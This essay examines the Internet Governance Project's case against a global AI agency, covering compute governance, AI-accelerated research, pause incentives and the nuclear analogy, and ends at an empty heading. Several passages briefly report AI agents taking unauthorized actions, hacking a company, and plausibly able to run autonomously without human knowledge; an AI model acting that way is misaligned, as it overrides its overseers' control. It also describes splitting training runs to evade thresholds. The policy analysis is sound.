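# The Internet Governance Project's case against a global AI agency

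## What is the Internet Governance Project, and what kind of AI agency does it oppose?

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) is a policy research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that opposes plans to put artificial intelligence under one global authority. Its director, Milton Mueller, argues that no clear line separates AI from computing in general, so governing AI would require controlling data, computing power, networks and software everywhere. IGP also argues that rival governments would not submit to such control, and it prefers rules for particular uses of AI.

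No global AI agency exists. Since 2023, the head of OpenAI, the UN Secretary-General and, in September 2026, the leaders of about twenty countries have supported the idea. The best-known model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs.

### The group and its commitments

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) dates from 2004. Its members are professors, postdoctoral researchers and students at Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy, according to its *About Us* page. The group moved there with Mueller when he left Syracuse University in 2015. The Ford Foundation gave it a first grant in 2006. Later money came from the US National Science Foundation, the Next Generation Infrastructure foundation and "other private-sector organizations and foundations", which the page does not name. The page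 therefore does not show whether technology companies fund any of the group's current work.

For most of its life, IGP has studied how the internet's domain names and addresses are managed. ICANN, a private non-profit corporation, coordinates domain names and the top level of address allocation, and for years the US government oversaw this work. IGP campaigned for Washington to give up that oversight, which it did in 2016. Members of the group helped to work out the handover, and one of its papers supplied part of the design for the affiliate that now runs the central registries. IGP also fought to keep governments in a purely advisory role inside ICANN. Its other subjects include routing security and the market in internet addresses. Mueller's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2019 article on whether a new institution could credibly identify who was behind a cyberattack. IGP tried to get a neutral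 international body of that kind started, so it does not oppose all international institutions.

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) is open about its politics. It regards unfettered communication as an individual right, wants "maximal freedom to deploy and develop information technology" within the limits of such rights, and favours competitive markets and free trade in information services. Its AI work reflects the same views. It announced a workshop on "spontaneous and emergent order in AI governance" with the Institute for Humane Studies, an American organisation that promotes classical liberal scholarship. IGP held these views long before anyone proposed an AI agency, so its opposition to one is unsurprising, and its arguments have to be judged on their merits rather than on its reputation for independence.

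### Governments alone, or governments among others

IGP's quarrel with global agencies grows out of an older dispute about who should make rules for the internet.

Under intergovernmental governance, states negotiate and make the decisions. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that allocates radio spectrum and satellite orbits, works this way. Its member states elect its leaders, and in 2022 they chose an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian candidate for secretary-general by 139 votes to 25. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) said that governments' deep disagreements about how to regulate the internet have surfaced in the union's increasingly contentious elections, and it expected similar splits over AI.

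Multistakeholder governance gives companies, engineers, civil society and governments a part in the same process. ICANN is the standard example. Technical experts, non-commercial users and firms that sell domain names help make its policy, while governments sit on a committee whose advice the board can reject.

An agency modeled on the IAEA would be intergovernmental, but not every proposed agency would be. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early attempt to classify the options, describes an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that could be intergovernmental or not. IGP's distrust of state-run bodies would be a much weaker objection to a version that is not intergovernmental.

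### What the IAEA does

Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, and its founding purpose was to spread peaceful nuclear technology (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). The agency still helps countries with power reactors, radiotherapy and crop research. Afina and Lewis are security researchers who reject the analogy between nuclear and AI governance independently of IGP.

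AI policymakers are interested in the other task, known as safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA verify that its nuclear material stays in civilian use. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. The agency audits this declaration, puts seals and cameras on stores and equipment, and sends inspectors to take measurements and samples. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have no such duty and open to inspectors only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

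When inspectors find a breach, the case goes to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can declare the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The council then decides on any punishment, which any of those same five powers can veto. The agency can do little more than withdraw its assistance and suspend a member's privileges. It publishes safety standards for nuclear power stations, but national regulators license them.

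### The proposals of 2023

On 22 May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence.

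Under their plan, any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train and run a model), would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them and under what security. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this feasible. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The three also suggested an agreement, backed by the authority, to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI capability. They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, and they thought individual countries rather than the authority should decide questions such as what an AI may say.

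This goes well beyond the IAEA, which can inspect a reactor but has no general power to keep one from operating. In explaining why they were building the technology at all, OpenAI's leaders also conceded that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. That concession is in tension with the rest of what they wrote. IGP later said much the same about a pause, but it concluded that nobody should attempt such control, while OpenAI concluded that it had to build superintelligence and get it right.

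António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea three weeks later. At a news conference on 12 June, mainly about online misinformation, he said he would look favourably on a new UN agency for AI and offered the IAEA as a model, describing it as "knowledge-based" with some regulatory powers (Fortune, 2023). But he added that "only member states can create it", according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. He could appoint advisers himself, and formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, but an agency with powers over governments would need those governments' consent.

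It was never very clear which powers Guterres had in mind for a new AI entity. In a speech published by the United Nations, he welcomed calls for one and named as models the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes reports. Other leaders had something different in mind. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* records that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted a counterpart to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which does research and has no regulatory role.

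### Four degrees of power

An objection that defeats one of these designs may not apply to another, so the scale below orders them by what the agency could do, from the mildest power to the strongest.

| Step | What the agency could do | Nearest existing body |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific assessment | Review and publish the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it carries | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
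| 2. Standards and incident reporting | Write common safety standards and collect reports of serious incidents | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| 3. Inspection and verification | Check whether states and companies keep to what they have agreed | IAEA, through its safeguards |
| 4. Licensing or a halt | Refuse permission to train or release a model, or stop development | No global body; national regulators of aircraft and medicines |

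Step 1 is already under way at the UN. The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that member states adopted in September 2024, started work on a scientific panel for AI, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*.

The most prominent advocates of steps 2 and 3 are heads of government. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement of 21 September, has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The signatories want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI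 passes agreed capability thresholds. The proposal ends at step 3, since convening states falls well short of stopping a company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that neither the United States nor China had signed by 22 September.

The companies asked for something similar that week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that countries should agree on common testing standards and work out how to verify what models can do, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure that would constrain AI.

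Step 4 has supporters too, though few now describe a world agency. One design, discussed in Lawfare, would prohibit research on artificial general intelligence outside a single joint international project and use IAEA-style verification to catch cheating. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded to the leaders' statement by asking for more. His *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls for limits on the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow or pause frontier development if the need arose.

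The most developed licensing plans of 2026 are American. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) compared memos by Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three wanted a single US-led body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei went furthest, proposing a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. In February, Altman had told an audience in India that the world may need "something like the IAEA" for coordination (The Standard, *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*). By September, OpenAI was calling for a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). OpenAI still wants international coordination, but it seems to have abandoned, or at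 least postponed, the global inspectorate in its 2023 text.

### Where IGP's opposition falls

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) has argued most directly against step 4. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the "AI Pause"* (2026) calls a global pause unworkable because every government and every computer firm would have to observe it, and several would not. The article is also relevant to step 3. In it, IGP argues that governments would not be "eager to expose" their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspection, although it allows that research on verification methods might be useful. The article does not discuss an agency on the IAEA model. Reading it as a case against one is therefore an inference, though a small one, because the authority OpenAI described in 2023 would have needed the power both to inspect and to restrict.

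Mueller's academic work makes a broader claim. The July 2024 working paper *Rethinking AI Governance* finds that proposals to "govern AI" tend to be infeasible, to centralise power to an extraordinary degree, or both. The abstract of a related article, reproduced in The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing*, equates governing AI with "total control of distributed computing". Taken literally, Mueller's claim would rule out even step 2 wherever the standards covered AI in general rather than a particular use of it. It is hard to see how the claim could apply to step 1, since a panel that publishes reports controls nobody's computers. Both readings are inferences from Mueller's general claim.

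IGP is also suspicious of national governments. In June 2026 a US executive order created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give federal agencies confidential access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Many advocates of market-led AI were content with the scheme because it was voluntary and the period had been cut from 90 days. IGP was more concerned about security agencies reviewing information technology before release. It cited the precedent of encryption, which the US government classed as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep from civilians.

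## Is AI a distinct technology and danger that needs its own agency?

The US government found encryption hard to contain partly because it is software, which runs on any computer. Mueller sees AI in much the same way, and says an agency would have nothing as definite to inspect as nuclear material. Mueller also makes a logically independent claim, that the danger people most often cite as a reason for creating an AI agency isn't real.

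### The distributed-computing argument

Mueller made the first claim in "It's just distributed computing", a 2025 article in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. Distributed computing is work that many machines share over a network. The argument runs in five steps:

1. AI is not a single technology. It is a varied set of applications of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote by hand.
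2. These applications depend on a worldwide system with four elements: computing devices, networks, data and software. Mueller calls this system the digital ecosystem.
3. Anyone who wants authority over AI capabilities therefore has to control all four elements.
4. Control of all four amounts to control of distributed computing as a whole.
5. Governments should therefore regulate specific applications of machine learning instead.

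Mueller supports the first two steps mainly with history. Computers have had primitive forms of AI since the 1950s. Three case studies in the article describe large machine-learning applications that date from the rise of the internet and provoked the disputes people now associate with AI. For the third step, Mueller works out which elements five recent proposals to govern AI would have to control.

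According to the 2024 conference paper, most "AI governance" would in practice mean comprehensive rules for data, controls on the production and sale of chips, and regulation of cloud companies and software. Mueller expects restrictions on that scale to substantially reduce free expression, competition and the freedom to try new uses of computing.

The history is not enough to support Mueller's conclusion, because a technology with a long past can reach a point where it needs new rules. Nuclear weapons grew out of ordinary physics and chemical engineering, and governments still had good reason to set up a separate agency for nuclear material. Step 3 matters more because, if it is right, any agency with real power over AI would need power over nearly everything digital.

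An invented case helps to test it. Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size, and a company sets out to do so in secret. An agency that tried to stop this one run through all four elements would have to watch the following:

| Element | What the agency would monitor |
|---|---|
| Devices | Who owns advanced AI chips, where they are, and whether thousands of them are working on one long job |
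| Networks | Heavy traffic between data centres, in case the company splits the run among several sites |
| Data | Who is gathering very large collections of text, images and code |
| Software | Training programs, new methods that reduce the computing needed, and copies of existing models that could serve as a starting point |

Overseeing the first row would resemble customs work and auditing. The last two would require far more intrusive oversight, because text and code are everywhere and an agency could hardly track them without watching what people publish and copy. Mueller's worry about free expression is strongest for those two.

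A rule can instead cover one application, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A medical regulator can require the maker to show how often the program misses a tumour, and in which patients, before hospitals may use it. The regulator doesn't need to know how many chips the maker used or where they were. Any country can write such a rule without waiting for others, and most already have an office that could enforce it.

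But a rule about an application of AI takes effect only when somebody uses a model for that application. A thief who copies a model, or a group that wants help with a biological weapon, will not ask for approval. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, which is too late if the abilities are dangerous enough.

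### Compute as the point of control

Step 3 also has a gap, because controlling one necessary ingredient can be enough to prevent something from being made. A nuclear bomb needs explosives, electronics and a workable design as well as uranium or plutonium, but IAEA safeguards concentrate on the nuclear material. Advocates of compute governance want to focus on AI chips in the same way.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, applies the idea only to frontier models. In 2024 that meant training runs of about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations or more, which only a few companies could afford, and only once or twice a year. Many stages of the chip supply chain have one to three firms, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield thought that a run in 2030 might take tens of millions of high-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity,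 as much as a city of a million people uses, and a project of that size is difficult to hide.

Belfield's scheme starts with national regulation. A company would notify its government before training a frontier model, and eventually would have to submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. Large data centres would report how they use their chips. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing. Inspectors could later check chips for tampering, and regulators could test finished models before release.

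An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems, and promote research and wider access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency with a registry of advanced chips and random audits, and countries could import these chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

This is a serious answer to Mueller, because it leaves alone phones, laptops, hospital software and almost everyone who uses AI. But besides watching chips, Belfield also wants governments to set security standards for AI developers, including for their staff, and possibly to decide which frontier models may be sold. Those powers cover software as well as devices, but only at the five to ten companies Belfield thinks matter. Step 3 is therefore too strong as a claim about frontier models, though it is much more plausible as a warning to anyone who wants authority over AI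 in general.

Belfield acknowledges that the design depends on AI continuing to improve largely through more compute. The scheme would be "much less motivating" if developers found much better algorithms or learned to train large models on scattered machines.

### Distributed and decentralised training

AI models can already be trained on scattered machines to some extent. In the usual method, several copies of a model learn from different portions of the data and pool what they have learned. The copies used to exchange updates so often that the chips had to be close together and linked by very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that often cut this communication by a factor of 500, which might make ordinary internet speeds enough.

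They distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres, usually because no single site can get enough electricity. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their chips and nobody is in overall charge. No project had fully achieved this by 2025, but start-ups had trained models with around 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on chips on different continents. In one of these runs, the copies of the model synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The resulting models performed worse than others of similar size.

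Both kinds make cheating easier. A company could split a forbidden run into pieces that each fall below the legal threshold and rent the computing from several cloud providers. An agency could detect this only if it had data on the traffic among those machines and the providers shared information with one another. It would then have to deal with networks, the second row of the table, which a compute agency had hoped to leave alone. A fully decentralised run would be even harder to police, because there would be no operator the agency could order to stop.

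Even so, Kryś and colleagues expect controls on compute to remain useful. Low-communication training spreads computation across sites without reducing the amount a model needs, and the largest companies can also adopt any improvement. With distributed training, an inspector has to find several enormous sites instead of one, but they still belong to the same few owners. Decentralised training would support Mueller's argument if it caught up with the frontier, but in 2025 it was well behind.

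### "The Myth of AGI"

All this monitoring is hard to justify unless frontier AI is unusually dangerous. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller (2024) argues that much of the urgency behind AI governance comes from a fear of human extinction that depends on three fallacies. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

The first alleged fallacy is that a machine can have general, human-like intelligence, an idea the Internet Governance Project (2024) calls fundamentally flawed in a summary. The distributed-computing argument supports this objection, because if AI is a collection of applications, there may be no single faculty that could grow until it surpassed people at everything.

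The second is anthropomorphism. Mueller objects to crediting "human-built machines" with goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. A chess program plays to win because its makers gave it that objective, and it does not mind being switched off. On this view, stories in which an AI fights for its survival give it a motive that belongs to living things.

The third is the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. A machine that calculates better than any person would still need electricity, factories and people willing to carry out its instructions.

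Mueller concludes that belief in an all-powerful AI pushes governments towards precautionary rules for the design of every AI application, and towards control of the whole digital ecosystem, which would stifle competition and centralise power. Meanwhile, he argues, they neglect the more ordinary harms that particular uses and users cause.

The third point is too strict, since an AI system could do terrible damage with far less than unlimited power. Belfield wants oversight partly because frontier models may help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons, a danger that depends on none of the three assumptions. Mueller can treat this as a matter of specific uses and users, but a rule about use will do little to deter someone already planning a mass killing. Checking the model before release has an obvious advantage for that risk.

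### AI that speeds up AI research

Mueller also criticizes the extinction scenarios for lacking empirical evidence. Many of them depend on recursive self-improvement, and since 2024 researchers have been able to measure an early stage of it.

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that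 AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than what METR measured. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which METR found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration,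 according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and this counts in METR's favour.

A doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

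Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, doubling the output from the same experimental compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own at about twelve. The model is crude, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

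People still direct this work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic's own account, *When AI builds itself*, places models that build and train their successors at an unspecified future date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

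This weakens the 2024 paper's claim that AI creates no distinctive governance problems more than it weakens the rest of Mueller's case. Mueller could answer, correctly, that computers have always helped engineers design better computers. But if METR is right, AI has roughly doubled one leading company's rate of progress within about a year, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop further acceleration over the next year. Earlier software did not pose this problem for regulators that take several years to write a rule.

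The acceleration also weakens the case for application-specific rules, because much of it took place inside Anthropic, on models the company had not released. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. A regulator of medical or financial software would have had no reason to look further. This supports giving some outside body access to AI developers. It does not settle whether that body should be global, since a national regulator could demand the same data.

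The Internet Governance Project's argument that three beliefs about AI are fallacies holds up better. METR measured well-specified tasks, so its result does not establish that a machine can have general intelligence, although AI could transform AI research without it. The assessment has no bearing on whether superior intelligence would bring unlimited power, and METR did not study machine motives in it. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a separate investigation of four companies, which concluded that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running autonomously without human knowledge.

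METR's finding is also a problem for Belfield. If algorithms are improving faster, the compute needed for any given level of ability is falling faster. Suppose, for illustration, that it used to fall threefold each year. At two to three times the old rate of improvement, it would fall between 9-fold and 27-fold, and an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations one year would take roughly 10<sup>25</sup> or fewer the next. Secrecy would slow the spread of such methods, which is why Anthropic made its redactions, but methods leak and other companies rediscover them. An agency that kept its threshold fixed would miss a growing number of dangerous models. If it lowered the threshold to keep up, it would have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips, and would gradually move towards the general control of computing that Mueller warns about.

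## Could a global AI agency make states comply?

Even if a global AI agency could find every large training run, it would still need governments to let its inspectors in and to stop work when told to. In June 2026, IGP argued that powerful governments would do neither. IGP was replying to Anthropic, which had just asked for a way to pause AI development.

### Anthropic's proposal

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily halting frontier development so that society and research on controlling AI could catch up, but they did not call for an immediate pause. According to Quartz, Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

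A joint pause would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. They would also need to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide disputes. Anthropic expected to join if the others verifiably did. It thought pausing alone would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead.

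Clark and Favaro conceded to sceptics that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its ingredients have many ordinary uses, and that a developer that secretly continues may gain an advantage. As proof that rivals can verify an agreement, they cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles. But such regimes took decades to build, and Clark and Favaro did not think the world had that much time.

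By September Anthropic's chief executive wanted more than an option, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

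### IGP's argument, step by step

The Internet Governance Project answered Anthropic on 7 June, mostly by quoting a passage it had published in *Telecommunications Policy* about a year and a half earlier. The passage makes six claims:

1. A moratorium works only if every government and every firm in the computer industry observes it.
2. The United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India are unlikely to trust one another enough to stop.
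3. They would not want foreign states or companies to inspect their advanced hardware and software.
4. Leadership in AI supposedly brings military and commercial advantages, so each state and company has a strong incentive to break the agreement.
5. Even if inspectors reliably caught a cheat, the other governments could not force a large and powerful state to comply.
6. A pause that did work would involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

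The first claim is too broad as an answer to Anthropic, which wanted to bind only developers at or near the frontier. Anthropic's narrow scope also weakens the sixth claim, at least until other companies catch up and a pause has to cover far more of the industry.

Claims 2 to 5 do not depend on the first, because distrust between two states is enough to wreck an agreement. Anthropic's history gives these claims some support. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that the company had retreated from an earlier internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and that it blamed a political climate that favoured national competitiveness. A government that fears a military rival will probably find such a pledge even harder to keep.

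### An illustration with two states

To illustrate the incentives, suppose two states each choose whether to pause or race. This example is not IGP's, and the numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is State A's result, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2.

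Suppose an agency catches a lone racer with probability *p*, and the racer then suffers a penalty *F*. Racing alone is worth 4 − *pF* on average. Pausing is at least as good only if 3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, so *pF* must be at least 1. If the agency catches half of all lone racers, the penalty has to be at least 2. If it catches every one but the penalty is only 0.1, racing alone is still worth 3.9, which illustrates IGP's fifth claim that even perfect inspection doesn't deter a state that nobody can punish.

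However, states can impose one penalty themselves. If A catches B racing, A can start racing again, which cuts B's result from 4 to 2. This penalty of 2 is enough to deter B if A has at least an even chance of finding out in time. The 1987 missile treaty rested on a similar threat. Neither superpower could punish the other directly, but each could rebuild its missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. The threat would be much weaker for AI if a few months' secret lead proved decisive.

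The example also leaves out the danger that racing may pose to the racer. Suppose a state that races while the other pauses has its payoff reduced by *d*, perhaps because it might lose control of a system it built in a hurry. The lone racer then gets 4 − *d*. If *d* is at least 1, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, even without a penalty.

A mutual race remains stable too, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 2 from racing and only 1 from pausing. The outcome therefore depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 1 + 2*q* to A and racing is worth 2 + (2 − *d*)*q*, so pausing is at least as good when *q* ≥ 1/*d*. A has to be certain that B will pause if *d* is 1, but a probability of one half is enough if *d* is 2. Inspection is useful even without any power to punish, because it gives each state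 reason to believe the other will pause.

So much depends on how dangerous governments think a race is. Mueller argues in "The Myth of AGI" that the fear of an all-powerful AI rests on fallacies, so he would presumably put *d* near zero, and IGP's pessimism about a pause then makes sense. But IGP also calls the advantages of leadership in AI "alleged". If they are small, so is the temptation to cheat, and IGP's argument works only because governments believe in advantages that IGP doubts.

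Some evidence from 2026 suggests that developers do see a danger to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic halted its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in such training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies acted without a treaty, but the pauses were brief and partial, and Anthropic soon resumed most of the work.

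### What IGP learned from cyberattacks

IGP also argues from experience. It says it learned from its campaign for a neutral cyber attribution body that designing an institution is easier than getting rival states to commit to one.

Microsoft had suggested the idea in 2016, modelled on the IAEA. The Internet Governance Project (2017) preferred a version that excluded governments, proposed by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND gave three reasons for excluding them: states will not share the intelligence behind their accusations, they accuse one another for political purposes, and they would steer investigators away from their own hacking.

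A year later, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues set out IGP's view of the obstacles in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*. They asked why a country would pay for an organisation whose job was to expose its spies. The companies with the best forensic skills also had little reason to share them for free. They still ended the paper by calling global consensus possible.

IGP and ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, then tried to form an informal network of universities and civil society groups. At a 2019 workshop in Zurich, one government said that states would not accept the network's results without a treaty. The Internet Governance Project (2019) thought such a treaty was unlikely and would take a long time even if states agreed to one. Officials at the workshop also said that naming an attacker was a job for states. According to ICT4Peace's *IGF 2019 Liveblog* (2019), Mueller said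 the trust problems seemed insurmountable because many governments would object to their adversaries taking part.

This is first-hand evidence that bears directly on claims 2 and 3, but it is only one case, and it differs from a pause in two ways. A state that submits to an attribution body exposes its own hackers for little certain benefit, while a state that pauses AI development gets its rival's restraint. Governments could also do without an attribution body because private groups already identify attackers, whereas a pause has no comparable substitute. The legal scholar Eichensehr found that companies and other private groups often identify attackers faster and in more detail than governments do. In IGP's own count of 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018, private groups acting alone had named a culprit in 48.

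### National security control

In its reply to Anthropic, IGP also warns about what governments would do with any control they gained. It regards the militarisation of AI as the real risk, and thinks Anthropic's talk of danger encourages American officials to treat AI as a weapon against China. The immediate target of its criticism was the June 2026 executive order, under which federal agencies were to write classified tests to determine which models the review scheme covers.

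According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department that month ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. The order gave the warning some weight. A government that forbids foreigners to use a model is also unlikely to invite Chinese officials to inspect the model's code.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

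Afina and Lewis explain that IAEA safeguards work partly because inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Software leaves no such traces. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to these materials, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that they are a poor one. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese firms may learn to make their own.

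The IAEA's record with unwilling states is better than its critics sometimes imply. Afina and Lewis reject the IAEA as a model for AI, but they call its safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They also say the agency helped reverse most of the breaches it found, though not North Korea's.

The consequences of a breach depend on the great powers. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes the case of Iran. Whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme, inspectors confirmed the violation, and sanctions led Iran to negotiate. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew two years later, and the deal lost much of its force.

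The body that polices chemical weapons has had similar trouble. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organisation opened no official investigation.

The United States and China are the states that an AI agency would most need to restrain. Both can veto Security Council action, and neither has to accept IAEA safeguards. An AI agency would therefore have to start by restraining these two states, which the IAEA has never had to do. This inference goes beyond what IGP wrote, but it supports IGP's fifth claim better than any of IGP's own examples.

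Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, citing the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies and the lack of shared alarm like that after Hiroshima. Many advise against copying any one existing institution. But Hatz's main finding is that the comparison remains useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings from past failures, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

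One of those failures is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to some of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily say the same of a pause that Anthropic proposes while Anthropic leads. On one account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. So great powers have accepted limits when they thought the limits served them, which is the situation in the example once *d* is large.

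### The reply from advocates of verification

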